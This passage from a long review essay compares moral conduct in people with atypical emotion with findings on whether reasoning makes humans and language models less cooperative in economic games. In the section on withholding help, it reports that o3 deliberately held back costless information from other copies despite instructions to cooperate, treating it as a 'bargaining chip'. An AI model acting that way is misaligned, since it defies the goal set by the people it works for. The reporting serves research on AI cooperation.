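Differences between the games may explain the disagreement. Fermin and colleagues' participants moved first, so a selfish player had to estimate how the partner would respond. Hackel and colleagues' students had no response to consider, so a selfish one could keep the money without thinking. If this explanation is right, selfish people use the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex both to calculate how a partner will respond and to go against their preference when they are generous for no gain. We then couldn't tell from activity there whether someone was using foresight, like Ben, or self-restraint, like the promise-keeper.

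The value-based account also explains why speed is an unreliable sign of emotion. Wills and colleagues describe an experiment in which players got back 30%, 50% or 90% of whatever they contributed to a group fund. Players contributed quickly when it cost them little and kept the money quickly when contributing cost them a lot. People decide fast when one option is clearly better for them, whether they feel this or work it out. A quick choice in an experiment that puts players under time pressure therefore does not have to be emotional.

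Hackel and colleagues acknowledge that a more flexible two-process theory could also explain their results. Generous students might have an intuitive pull towards giving and selfish students one towards keeping, and each group would need control to do the opposite. Rilling and colleagues proposed almost exactly this. The scans count against the claims that everyone is naturally selfish or that everyone is naturally generous, but they don't show that an explanation based on valuation should replace one based on emotion and control.

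As a check, the researchers asked students how good or bad they felt about giving and keeping. When they used these ratings instead of the students' choices to measure preference, they found the same patterns in both brain areas. The activity they attribute to value could therefore equally reflect how each option feels, which makes the two accounts look even closer. *How neurons, norms, and institutions shape group cooperation* (Van Bavel, Pärnamets and colleagues, 2022) describes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as a hub that combines information from several processes, including emotion, attention, memory and learning. Ana's scruples and the promise-keeper's rule could both feed into such a hub.

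## Moral conduct in people with atypical emotion

Most of the people in these experiments had ordinary emotions, so even someone as calculating as Ben might depend on those emotions. People with weak or unusual emotional responses are a harder test of the control route. If some of them behave morally by relying on rules, reasoning and self-control, morality doesn't require the usual emotions. Researchers have mainly studied psychopaths, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and autistic people.

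### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

Coeckelbergh's comparison between unfeeling robots and psychopaths assumes that psychopaths know the moral rules. Psychologists disagree about whether they do.

In 1995 Blair gave a small group of imprisoned psychopaths the test psychologists use to see whether children distinguish moral rules from conventions. Most children can make this distinction by age four, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*.

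The psychopaths did badly, as Blair's theory predicted, but they tended to say that breaking any of the rules was wrong, whoever allowed it. This is surprising because, as Levy (2013) points out in *Psychopaths and blame*, someone who sees every rule as a mere convention should say that hitting is fine if the teacher allows it. Blair suggested that the psychopaths hoped for early release and wanted to seem reformed. That is plausible, but it would make their answers poor evidence of what they believed.

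In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove the incentive to make a good impression by condemning everything. They told 109 prisoners that only half the offences on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them which. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, and the researchers concluded that there is too little evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

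Levy objects that this changed the question. Blair had asked prisoners what they thought, whereas Aharoni and his co-authors in effect asked them what most people think. An anthropologist can learn which acts a society condemns without condemning them herself, and some prisoners may similarly have used their intelligence to work out other people's opinions. Two results support Levy. Intelligence explained 54% of the variance in the prisoners' answers, and those who scored high on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did worse, although the total score made no difference.

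In a later experiment described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, some participants said whether they personally found an action acceptable, while others said whether society would. If psychopathic traits affected only people's knowledge of what society condemns, those traits should have predicted both sets of answers equally well. The results suggested that people with more of these traits differ both in what they know about society's standards and in what they accept themselves.

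For *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the participant pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. All three groups were less willing to cause harm with their own hands than by impersonal means such as throwing a switch, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. The psychopaths' emotions seemed weak, since they were the only group whose levels of the stress hormone cortisol didn't rise significantly during a stressful test. Cima and colleagues concluded that people don't need normal emotional responses to make these judgments, and that psychopaths know what is wrong but don't care.

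A study with only 14 psychopaths would probably have missed a small difference, and there does seem to be one. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual decisions in dilemmas and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. The larger correlation accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people. Psychopaths' moral judgments are therefore slightly unusual on average, but far less so than their reputation suggests.

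Participants could also give good answers without having to act on them, because Cima and colleagues only asked what they would do. Nine of the 14 psychopaths had committed murder or a sexual offence, yet the group was no more likely than the healthy men to say they would harm someone for their own benefit. Whatever they knew about right and wrong had not been enough to control their behaviour.

Psychopaths may be more unusual when they judge accidents. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders were more lenient than other offenders towards people who had hurt someone by accident. The researchers suggested that psychopaths don't appreciate what the victim has gone through. An ordinary person also knows that the harm was an accident, but finds it harder to disregard the victim's suffering.

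Levy argues that psychopaths deserve much less blame than other offenders, whether or not they know the rules. He thinks they have trouble imagining their own past and future, and so don't understand what makes a person's life valuable. On his view, a psychopath who hurts someone can intend only the kind of harm that an animal could also suffer. If Levy is right, psychopaths are not fully responsible moral agents. They might still behave well, and one who never hurt anyone would have no such harm to be excused for.

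### Self-control in people with psychopathic traits

Psychopaths commit more crimes than other people, but this is weak evidence that cognitive control can't replace moral emotion, because many psychopaths have poor impulse control as well as weak emotions. If one of them steals a car on a whim, we learn little about what an equally unfeeling person with excellent self-control would do.

In people with psychopathic traits, problems with self-control depend on the situation. *Identifying distinct profiles of impulsivity for the four facets of psychopathy* reports that these traits were most closely related to acting rashly when in a good mood, and least closely related to mistakes on a task that required holding back a response. Other research has also found only a weak correlation with tasks of this kind (−0.14). Many people with psychopathic traits can evidently stop themselves in a laboratory,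 but may not do so when they are excited.

A better test is to study people who have both psychopathic traits and good self-control. According to the compensatory model of psychopathy, some people develop unusually strong control because they have unusually strong antisocial impulses to hold back. Emily Lasko and David Chester tested this with seven years of data on 1,354 American teenagers who had all committed a serious offence. The teenagers answered questions every six months about their psychopathic traits, their self-control and any new crimes (Young, 2020, *“Successful” psychopaths learn to control their antisocial impulses*). Lasko and Chester called those who didn't reoffend "successful".

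Impulse control and the ability to suppress aggression grew faster in teenagers who started out more arrogant and manipulative. Ellwood (2021), in *Longitudinal study suggests greater impulse control separates ‘successful’ from ‘unsuccessful’ psychopaths*, reports Lasko and Chester's finding that these traits were nearly twice as strongly related to growth in impulse control, and more than twice as strongly related to growth in suppressing aggression, among those who didn't reoffend. The pattern was similar when they defined success as staying in school instead of not reoffending.

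This is encouraging evidence for the control route, but it doesn't show that better control caused the teenagers to stop offending. Staying in school and out of trouble might also improve a person's self-control. The teenagers reported their own crimes, and manipulative people have the motive and the skill to hide them. Steeper growth also doesn't mean they ended up with better control than other people. Lasko and Chester think successful psychopaths may improve faster than their less psychopathic peers but still not catch up.

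Some brain research also fits the compensatory model. *An investigation of the relationship between psychopathy and greater gray matter density* found that people with more "primary" psychopathic traits, such as callousness, had denser grey matter in a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps control impulses. It did not find this for "secondary" psychopathy, the more impulsive kind. As with the dorsolateral area in selfish people, we can't tell whether the extra grey matter explains the behaviour or results from it.

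Weak emotion still seems to make bad behaviour more likely. In a ten-year study of young people in residential care, *Limited prosocial emotions (LPE) specifier in conduct disorder and offending behavior*, those with higher scores for callous and unemotional traits later committed more violent offences, even after adjustment for other important risk factors. But some callous teenagers have few behavioural problems. *Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms and Their Correlates* describes one such group, who stayed callous over time but were not very anxious or quick to lash out. The researchers suggest that good regulation of emotion and behaviour might protect these teenagers. The teenagers might equally have had less to regulate, since someone who is seldom anxious or angry needs little self-control to stay calm.

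None of these studies separates calculated cooperation from principled control. A young offender who learns to hold back his temper because he doesn't want to return to prison is in the same position as Ben. Criminal records are a particularly poor way to tell the two apart, because they measure acts that the law punishes, which a calculating person also has reason to avoid. A psychopath could also lie to his friends and exploit his colleagues for years without breaking the law. To find someone on the control route who cooperates on principle, researchers would have to study how successful psychopaths treat people when they have nothing to gain by treating them well.

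### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

Most psychopaths have been unusual since childhood, whereas Damasio's patient Elliot had his brain tumour as an adult. Studying patients like him can show what happens to people who learn morality with normal emotions and then lose some of those emotions.

*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain damage, finds that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex typically judge moral dilemmas as other people do. The exception is dilemmas that involve seriously injuring someone with their own hands, where they are more willing than others to kill one person to save several. They also decide faster and show less of the slight sweating that accompanies emotion.

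Healthy people whose skin responds less strongly to these dilemmas are also more willing to endorse the killing. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* concludes from this and the evidence from patients that emotion causes at least some moral judgments. That seems right for the footbridge, but it leaves open what the emotion does. Cima and colleagues suggest that emotion may make an act seem more or less bad after some other process has identified it as wrong. A patient might then recognise that pushing the man is wrong but not find it wrong enough to outweigh five deaths.

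The patients also tend to judge acts by their results and neglect the person's intention. Suppose a man tries to poison a colleague's coffee, but the powder turns out to be sugar. Most people would condemn him for trying, but these patients may be reassured that the colleague is unharmed. The psychopaths in Young and colleagues' study made the opposite mistake, giving too little weight to a bad result. Both groups have reduced emotion but make different mistakes, so we can't treat reduced emotion as a single condition with a single effect on morality.

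These patients make poor decisions in daily life despite their good judgment. Elliot, for instance, managed his own affairs badly but was not cruel to others. A person who keeps his moral knowledge after such an injury may therefore mean well but be unreliable, because keeping a promise takes planning as well as good intentions.

The consequences are usually worse when the damage happens in childhood. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes two people, injured before age 10, who lacked empathy and behaved amorally in their early twenties. It also cites evidence that earlier damage does less harm to general cognition but more to social and moral reasoning. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, people injured before age 16 can become severely antisocial and fail to improve despite repeated attempts to correct them.

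The effects of frontal lobe damage also depend on which part is damaged. In most of the cases that *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* reviews, the children were four or younger when injured. Damage to the dorsolateral area, which researchers associate with control, impaired planning and similar abilities. Damage to the orbitofrontal and ventromedial areas was more disabling, and interfered with how the children learned to understand other people.

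One explanation is that the ventromedial area helps a child connect situations with the feelings that go with them. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests that someone injured as an adult can fall back on what they learned while the area was working, whereas a child has learned less. The article also considers a more general explanation, that distant parts of the brain need a healthy ventromedial area to develop normally. In that case the original injury leads to much wider damage, and the loss of emotion may be only part of the problem.

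These cases fit the developmental claim that people need emotion to acquire a sense of wrongdoing. But the injured children are often insensitive to the future consequences of their actions, so they may have trouble learning from any bad experience, whether a burnt hand or a crying playmate. The evidence is also weak, because such injuries are rare and doctors are more likely to publish a case if the child grows up to behave badly.

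### Kennett and McGeer on autistic people

Philosophers often explain psychopaths' behaviour by saying that they lack empathy. In *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002), Kennett pointed out a difficulty with this explanation. Psychologists had also described a lack of empathy as a central feature of autism. If empathy were the only source of morality, autistic people should share the psychopath's amoralism, but they don't seem to.

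Kennett argued that many autistic people find it hard to tell what others feel but care about doing the right thing, so they work out what that is. Suppose an autistic woman jokes about a colleague's divorce and doesn't notice that he is hurt. When a friend tells her, she is sorry, apologises, and decides not to joke about people's marriages again. She may sometimes apply this rule where it isn't needed, but she is conscientious, whereas a psychopath who noticed the colleague's pain straight away might have enjoyed it. Kennett concluded that the core moral motive is a concern to act on reasons, as Kant thought, and that Hume's followers had overestimated empathy.

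This would make the autistic woman a real example of principled control. Like the promise-keeper, she relies on a rule where someone else might rely on a feeling, and she is not seeking her own advantage. Unlike him, she may have to work hard to tell when the rule applies.

In *Varieties of moral agency* (2008), Victoria McGeer agreed that people can be moral without empathy but denied that reason alone moves them. She thought human moral concern has several emotional sources: attachment to other people, concern about one's place in a social group, and a desire for order and meaning in the world as a whole. On her account, many autistic people feel the desire for order especially strongly. They keep to moral rules because disorder and inconsistency trouble them, so their morality also rests on emotion.

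McGeer's proposal explains why someone might care about rules without reading faces well, but a person who loves order could become attached to any rule. A man might insist on keeping his promises and on sitting in the same seat on the bus, and be as upset by losing the seat as by breaking a promise. We could test whether he distinguishes them by telling him that a passenger with a bad leg needs the seat. If he gives it up willingly, he is responding to a reason and not just protecting his routine. McGeer could reply that the man must feel some concern for the passenger, or the information would not have moved him.

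Kennett and McGeer therefore agree about empathy but disagree about whether any motive can exist without affect. Better observation of autistic people is unlikely to settle this, because autistic people have feelings and Kennett doesn't claim otherwise. She needs to show that those feelings don't motivate them, but we can't remove the woman's regret about the joke to find out whether she would still apologise.

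### Alexithymia

The debate also started from a doubtful description of autism. Working out what someone feels is different from being affected by it, and people who have difficulty working out others' feelings may still be strongly affected by them. *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) argues that it is far from clear that autistic people lack moral empathy in the way philosophers often claim. It adds that people who aren't autistic have trouble empathising with those who are, and sometimes treat them badly as a result. If difficulty understanding a different kind of mind were a moral defect, both groups would have it.

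Alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions, may explain some of the earlier findings. It occurs in people with and without autism, but as many as half of autistic people score in the clinical range, according to *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*. That study found that people with more alexithymia felt less concern for others and were more willing to endorse harming one person for the greater good. An earlier study had found autistic people more willing than others to endorse such harm and attributed this to their difficulty in understanding other minds, but alexithymia may have been responsible instead.

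*Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* (Patil, Melsbach and colleagues, 2016) tested autistic adults on emotionally vivid dilemmas. Overall, they answered much as other people do, because two opposite tendencies cancelled out. Those with more alexithymia were more willing to harm one person to save others, because they felt less concern for the victim. Those with more autistic traits were less willing, because demanding social situations distressed them more. Someone who saw only the participants' answers could have wrongly concluded that they had ordinary emotions, or that they had judged without emotion.

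Brewer, Marsh and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia on Judgments of Moral Acceptability*, compared autistic and non-autistic people with similar levels of alexithymia. Participants identified the emotion a statement would evoke and judged whether making the statement was morally acceptable. *Emotional decision-making in autism spectrum disorder* explains the results by distinguishing judgments based on emotional information from judgments based on society's rules. Among non-autistic people, those with more alexithymia made more unusual judgments, which suggests that non-autistic people normally relied on emotion. Among autistic people, alexithymia made no difference, apparently because they weren't using emotional information.

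This is some of the best evidence that people can reach moral judgments without relying on emotion. It is still indirect, because the lack of a relationship with alexithymia doesn't show what the autistic participants used instead. It also fits poorly with Patil and colleagues' finding that distress influenced autistic people's answers. The tasks may explain the difference. Deciding whether to kill someone is much more upsetting than deciding whether a remark is acceptable, so the same person could rely on rules to judge the remark but be overwhelmed by feeling in the footbridge dilemma.

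### Reduced emotion and no emotion

All these people have some emotions. A psychopath who acts rashly when he is in a good mood can feel excitement, and researchers disagree about how well psychopaths recognise fear, sadness and anger in others. Cima and colleagues accept that the men they tested may have kept enough emotion, or the right kind, to judge the dilemmas normally. Patients with ventromedial damage often seem emotionally flat, but some react more strongly to what happens around them than they did before the damage.

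Evidence from people with very weak emotions can't show that moral behaviour is possible with no emotion at all. Moral judgment might need only a little emotion, just as a person needs only a small fraction of the vitamin C in a good diet to avoid scurvy. In that case, people with very weak emotions would do almost as well as anyone else, but people with none would fail.

The groups also lack different emotional abilities. The autistic woman may manage without reading her colleague's face because she regrets hurting him. Elliot could draw on decades of ordinary emotional experience, and a successful psychopath may behave himself because he badly wants to stay out of prison. Each case suggests that one emotional ability is unnecessary for moral conduct, but together they don't show that someone could lack all of these abilities and still behave morally.

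## Whether more reasoning makes people and language models less cooperative

"Successful" psychopaths seem to stay out of trouble partly by thinking before they act. But some psychologists believe that thinking makes most people less cooperative, because their first impulse is to cooperate and only later do they notice what they could gain by not cooperating. If so, a machine that reasoned but felt nothing might be unlikely to behave morally. Researchers have tested the idea by hurrying people and by having language models reason at greater length.

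### People under time pressure

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported the best-known experiments in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012). Groups of four strangers played a public goods game once. The experimenters doubled the money players put into a common fund and split it equally, so a player got back only 50 cents of each dollar she contributed. People who decided quickly contributed more. To test whether speed was the cause, the researchers told some participants to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least that long. The hurried participants gave more.

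Rand and his colleagues explained this with the social heuristics hypothesis. In daily life people mostly deal with others they will meet again, so cooperating usually benefits them and becomes a habit, which they bring into the laboratory. Given time to think, they realise that the strangers they are playing with can't reward or punish them later, and some people keep the money. The hypothesis also predicts that thinking won't reduce cooperation that serves a player's own interest, as Ben's does in a long game.

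In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of the experiments. When they counted everyone, the hurried participants gave 0.4 percentage points less than those who had to wait. In the original data, also counting everyone, the hurried participants gave 8.6 points more. The original analysis had left out people who broke the time rule. When the laboratories left them out too, the hurried participants gave 10.4 points more.

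Excluding participants who miss a deadline can create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose time pressure changes nobody's choice. Half the participants are generous, decide in 5 seconds and give everything, and the other half are selfish, take 15 seconds and give nothing. With a 10-second limit, all the selfish participants miss the deadline. If the researchers exclude them, the hurried group seems to give 100% on average, while the group that has to wait gives 50%.

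Something like this probably happened in 2017, when 66% of the participants told to hurry missed the deadline and only 7.5% of those told to wait failed to do so. Including the people who missed the deadline does make the measured effect smaller, since they were never really hurried. But a real effect of 10 points on the third who met the deadline should still have raised the whole group's average by about 3.5 points, and the average didn't rise.

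Reviews that combine many experiments disagree too. Rand's 2016 review covered 67 studies that had encouraged either intuition or deliberation. As his hypothesis predicts, intuition increased cooperation by about 17% when cooperating could not benefit the player, and made no significant difference when it could. In 2020 Amanda Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments with more than 29,000 participants and found a much smaller effect, which was no longer detectable when they excluded six experiments that had told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. Those six could be evidence for the emotional route, but people told to follow their feelings may also infer that the experimenter hopes they will be generous.

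Valerio Capraro and Giorgia Cococcioni reported in 2016 that extreme time pressure and mental exhaustion made people more selfish. Capraro concluded in a wider 2024 review, which also covered honesty, altruism and reciprocity, that intuition mainly favours self-preservation. People's first impulses are to avoid being harmed, to avoid harming others (especially when that is risky), and to resist ending up with less than someone else. These impulses could lead to cooperation or defection, depending on which seems safer.

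So hurrying people probably has little effect on how much they cooperate on average, though it may affect generous and selfish people in opposite ways. Rand's hypothesis could still be right about where cooperative habits come from, but the experiments give little reason to think deliberation generally makes people selfish.

### Language models that write out their reasoning

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reports that three early chatbots, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, cooperated more than people generally do in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Developers have since introduced reasoning models, which they train to write out their working at length before answering.

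Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether reasoning makes language models less cooperative. They began with GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, in a single public goods game for four players. It contributed in 96 of 100 trials, but in only 33% of trials when they made it write 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half.

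They then compared four pairs of models, each with one model that answered directly and one that reasoned first. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model cooperated.

| Models compared | Prisoner's Dilemma, without and with reasoning | Public goods game, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 (OpenAI) | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking (Google) | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
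| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on (Anthropic) | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |

The reasoning models also gave away less in a dictator game, where the partner has no say. The other three games let models punish unfairness at their own expense, and the results were mixed. OpenAI's o1 punished thieves who had robbed somebody else less often than GPT-4o did (59% against 98%), but DeepSeek's and Anthropic's reasoning models punished them more often than their non-reasoning counterparts did.

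The effect of reasoning varied widely between models. It nearly eliminated cooperation in Google's pair and hardly changed it in Anthropic's, while DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. The two models in each of the first three pairs were trained separately, so something else in their training may explain part of the difference in cooperation between them.

Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it took advantage of GPT-4o's contributions. But GPT-4o gradually contributed less, and groups of only GPT-4o earned more than five times as much as groups of only o1. The o1 groups were like two players who both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and end up worse off than if they had both cooperated.

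*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each received 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally. Before each round, each player chose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and one where they could not.

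Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, or 94% of the maximum. People contributed 18.3 in the experiment on which the game was based. The other three non-reasoning models contributed about 14 or 15. The reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini contributed 9.2 and 5.4, and o1-mini joined the group with rewards and punishments only 28% of the time.

Some of the generosity may have come from a mistake. One explanation from Llama was that contributing everything would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". This is false unless other players reward the contribution, because with all seven players in one group, a player gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token contributed. A model that calculated the payoff correctly could therefore become less generous without any change in its values.

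### Changing only the amount of reasoning

A fairer test keeps the model the same and changes only how much it reasons. In one such test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated slightly less with its thinking switched on. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports two more. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it, while Claude Haiku 4.5's two rates were both around 40%, within a percentage point of each other.

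In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high-effort figure comes from a single run, so this is weak evidence that reasoning makes o3-mini cooperate. But the trend is the opposite of what we would expect if more reasoning always made models selfish.

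GPT-4o is the exception, since its cooperation fell sharply when it had to reason in steps. The steps may explain why. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o write its own lists of sub-problems, and one list ended with an instruction to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", which would make a selfish answer more likely.

Models that don't reason aren't reliably cooperative either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested several without explicit reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, however much of the game's history it was given. The cooperation rate of GPT-OSS-20B fell from 99% when given one past round to 25% when given 80. In some other games, the same model could cooperate in one run and stop cooperating in the next.

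### Newer models and the last round

Affonso tested 25 language models from seven developers on 38 games, including ten about cooperation. The models performed similarly at coordinating and at thinking several steps ahead, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of this variation than whether the model was a reasoning model.

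Cooperation could also change a great deal between generations of the same company's models. Among OpenAI's smaller models, it fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's models, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash, which suggests that better reasoning does not always undermine cooperation.

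de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared three older models with three newer reasoning models in a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The newer ones (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated between 52% and 57% of the time. The older ones ranged from 43% to 57%, so there was no general decline. The newer models responded strongly to how their partner played. They cooperated in 91% of rounds with a generous partner and 18% with an exploitative one.

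The researchers also had the models play a "harmony game", in which each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so selfish and kind players should both cooperate. The newer models cooperated every time, but the older ones did so only about 60% of the time. GPT-4o sometimes defected because its partner had defected, although this lowered its own score. The older models' choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma may therefore be weak evidence of whether they were selfish or kind, because they didn't fully understand the payoffs.

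Ben acts differently from Ana and the promise-keeper in the last round, and some models differ from each other there too. With a generous partner, Claude 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. In Affonso's ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20% for people in similar experiments. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most rounds up to the ninth but never in the tenth.

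GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro behaved as Ben would. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, and notes that they mention fairness in their explanations even in the last round. But he accepts that these models may simply not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by pointing out that defecting in the last round carries no penalty and seeing whether the model still cooperates.

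### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Users might still get a selfish model to cooperate by changing the game. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this, using six models and four games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. They told every model to maximise its own points. In games played only once, all the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, often cooperated.

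The researchers then added one of four arrangements:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but can see a new partner's recent record. In one version they can also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them. It might cooperate on behalf of both players if both use it, and defect if only one does.
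- **Contracts:** players can agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does.

A contract can make cooperating the better choice for a selfish player, even in a single round. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in *CoopEval*, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and someone who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. If the players agree that a lone defector must give the cooperator 1.5 points, a player facing a cooperator gets 1.5 points for defecting and 2 for cooperating. A player facing a defector gets 1 point for defecting and 1.5 for cooperating. A selfish player should therefore cooperate whatever the other does.

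The table shows the models' average earnings across the four games, scaled so that 0 is what they would earn if everyone defected and 1 is what they would earn if everyone cooperated. The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
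| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any arrangement to support cooperation, competition drove out the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediation or contracts, competition favoured models that cooperated with one another. Reputation worked badly, although in theory it can support cooperation as well as the other arrangements. Models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record yet.

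When the models explained their choices under these arrangements, they most often mentioned their own gains and the best strategy against the other players. This calculated cooperation shows that reasoning can lead a selfish model to cooperate when the rules reward it. The models would presumably stop cooperating if the rewards ended, since most defected without an arrangement.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

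Self-interest can't explain every failure to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. A copy could send information at no cost and still keep it. Each copy earned money only for tasks it completed itself, but the researchers told every copy to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

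If a model's copies had asked for everything they needed and answered every request, they would have completed about 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of this and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, while o3-mini, a weaker model, reached 50%. Across eight models, general ability did not predict performance, though eight is too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time to test whether the models were unwilling to cooperate or unable to. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could ask for information and complete tasks. When a program made all the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached 15%. Its written reasoning also suggests that it withheld information on purpose. It explicitly mentioned withholding or bargaining in 39% of its recorded thoughts, and in one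 it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro's and Claude Sonnet 4's recorded thoughts contained no such mentions.

The evidence about o3-mini is less convincing. It also did badly when a program made the requests, reaching only 17%, and Yadav and colleagues count this as unwillingness. But when the copies of o3-mini made their own requests, they answered 95% of those requests. The automatic requests may have been more than o3-mini could handle, or it may have responded differently to them than to requests another copy chose to make.

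o3 had no direct selfish reason to withhold information, and its instructions gave it a reason to share. It seems to have treated the task as a negotiation, in which people gain by holding something back. A bonus for each piece of information shared, worth 10% of the payment for a task, nearly tripled o3's output. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, shared nearly everything without a bonus. The difference between them must lie in the goals they were reasoning towards or in how they understood the situation.

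### Why reasoning can produce selfish answers

One explanation is that models were trained on game theory textbooks, in which a rational player defects in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that reasons may be more likely to recognise the game and give the textbook answer. The same textbooks describe tit for tat as a good strategy in repeated games, and Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 all mentioned it when explaining their moves to de Melo and colleagues. The explanation fits the general pattern of defection in single games and cooperation in long ones. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was presumably trained on similar books, and it still cooperated in 96% of single games after reasoning.

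The wording of the instructions also affects the results. Tewolde and colleagues asked the models to score as many points as possible, so those that defected in single games were following instructions. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) used instructions from a human experiment that had deliberately encouraged low offers. DeepSeek-R1 almost always gave its partner nothing in that study's dictator game, but it gave 28% on average in Li and Shirado's. In the ultimatum game, where the partner could reject an offer, adding one sentence that asked for human-like decisions made seven of the ten models more generous.

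Wording may also help explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemma but never more than 18.5% in any round of Affonso's games. Li and Shirado described cooperating as giving points to a partner, while Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters. But instructions can't be the whole explanation, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their models no goal, and o1-mini still adopted the goal of maximising its personal gain.

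The model may have picked up this tendency in training. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and many of the practice problems are in mathematics or programming and have one right answer. A model trained this way might treat a game as another problem to solve, with the most points for itself as the solution. Li and Shirado suggest that the tendency could also arise because some reasoning techniques go back to programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. This is speculative, because a technique developed for poker does not necessarily make a model pursue a poker player's aims.

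The training explanation fits o1 and OpenAI's smaller models quite well. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that developers train newer models without explicit reasoning on text that reasoning models have written. If so, the explanation could also account for why those newer models defect. But Google's reasoning models have become more cooperative, so either this kind of training doesn't always make a model selfish or developers can counteract it. To measure the effect of the training, researchers would have to train copies of one model on different kinds of problem and then have them play the same games.

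### Written reasoning and cognitive control

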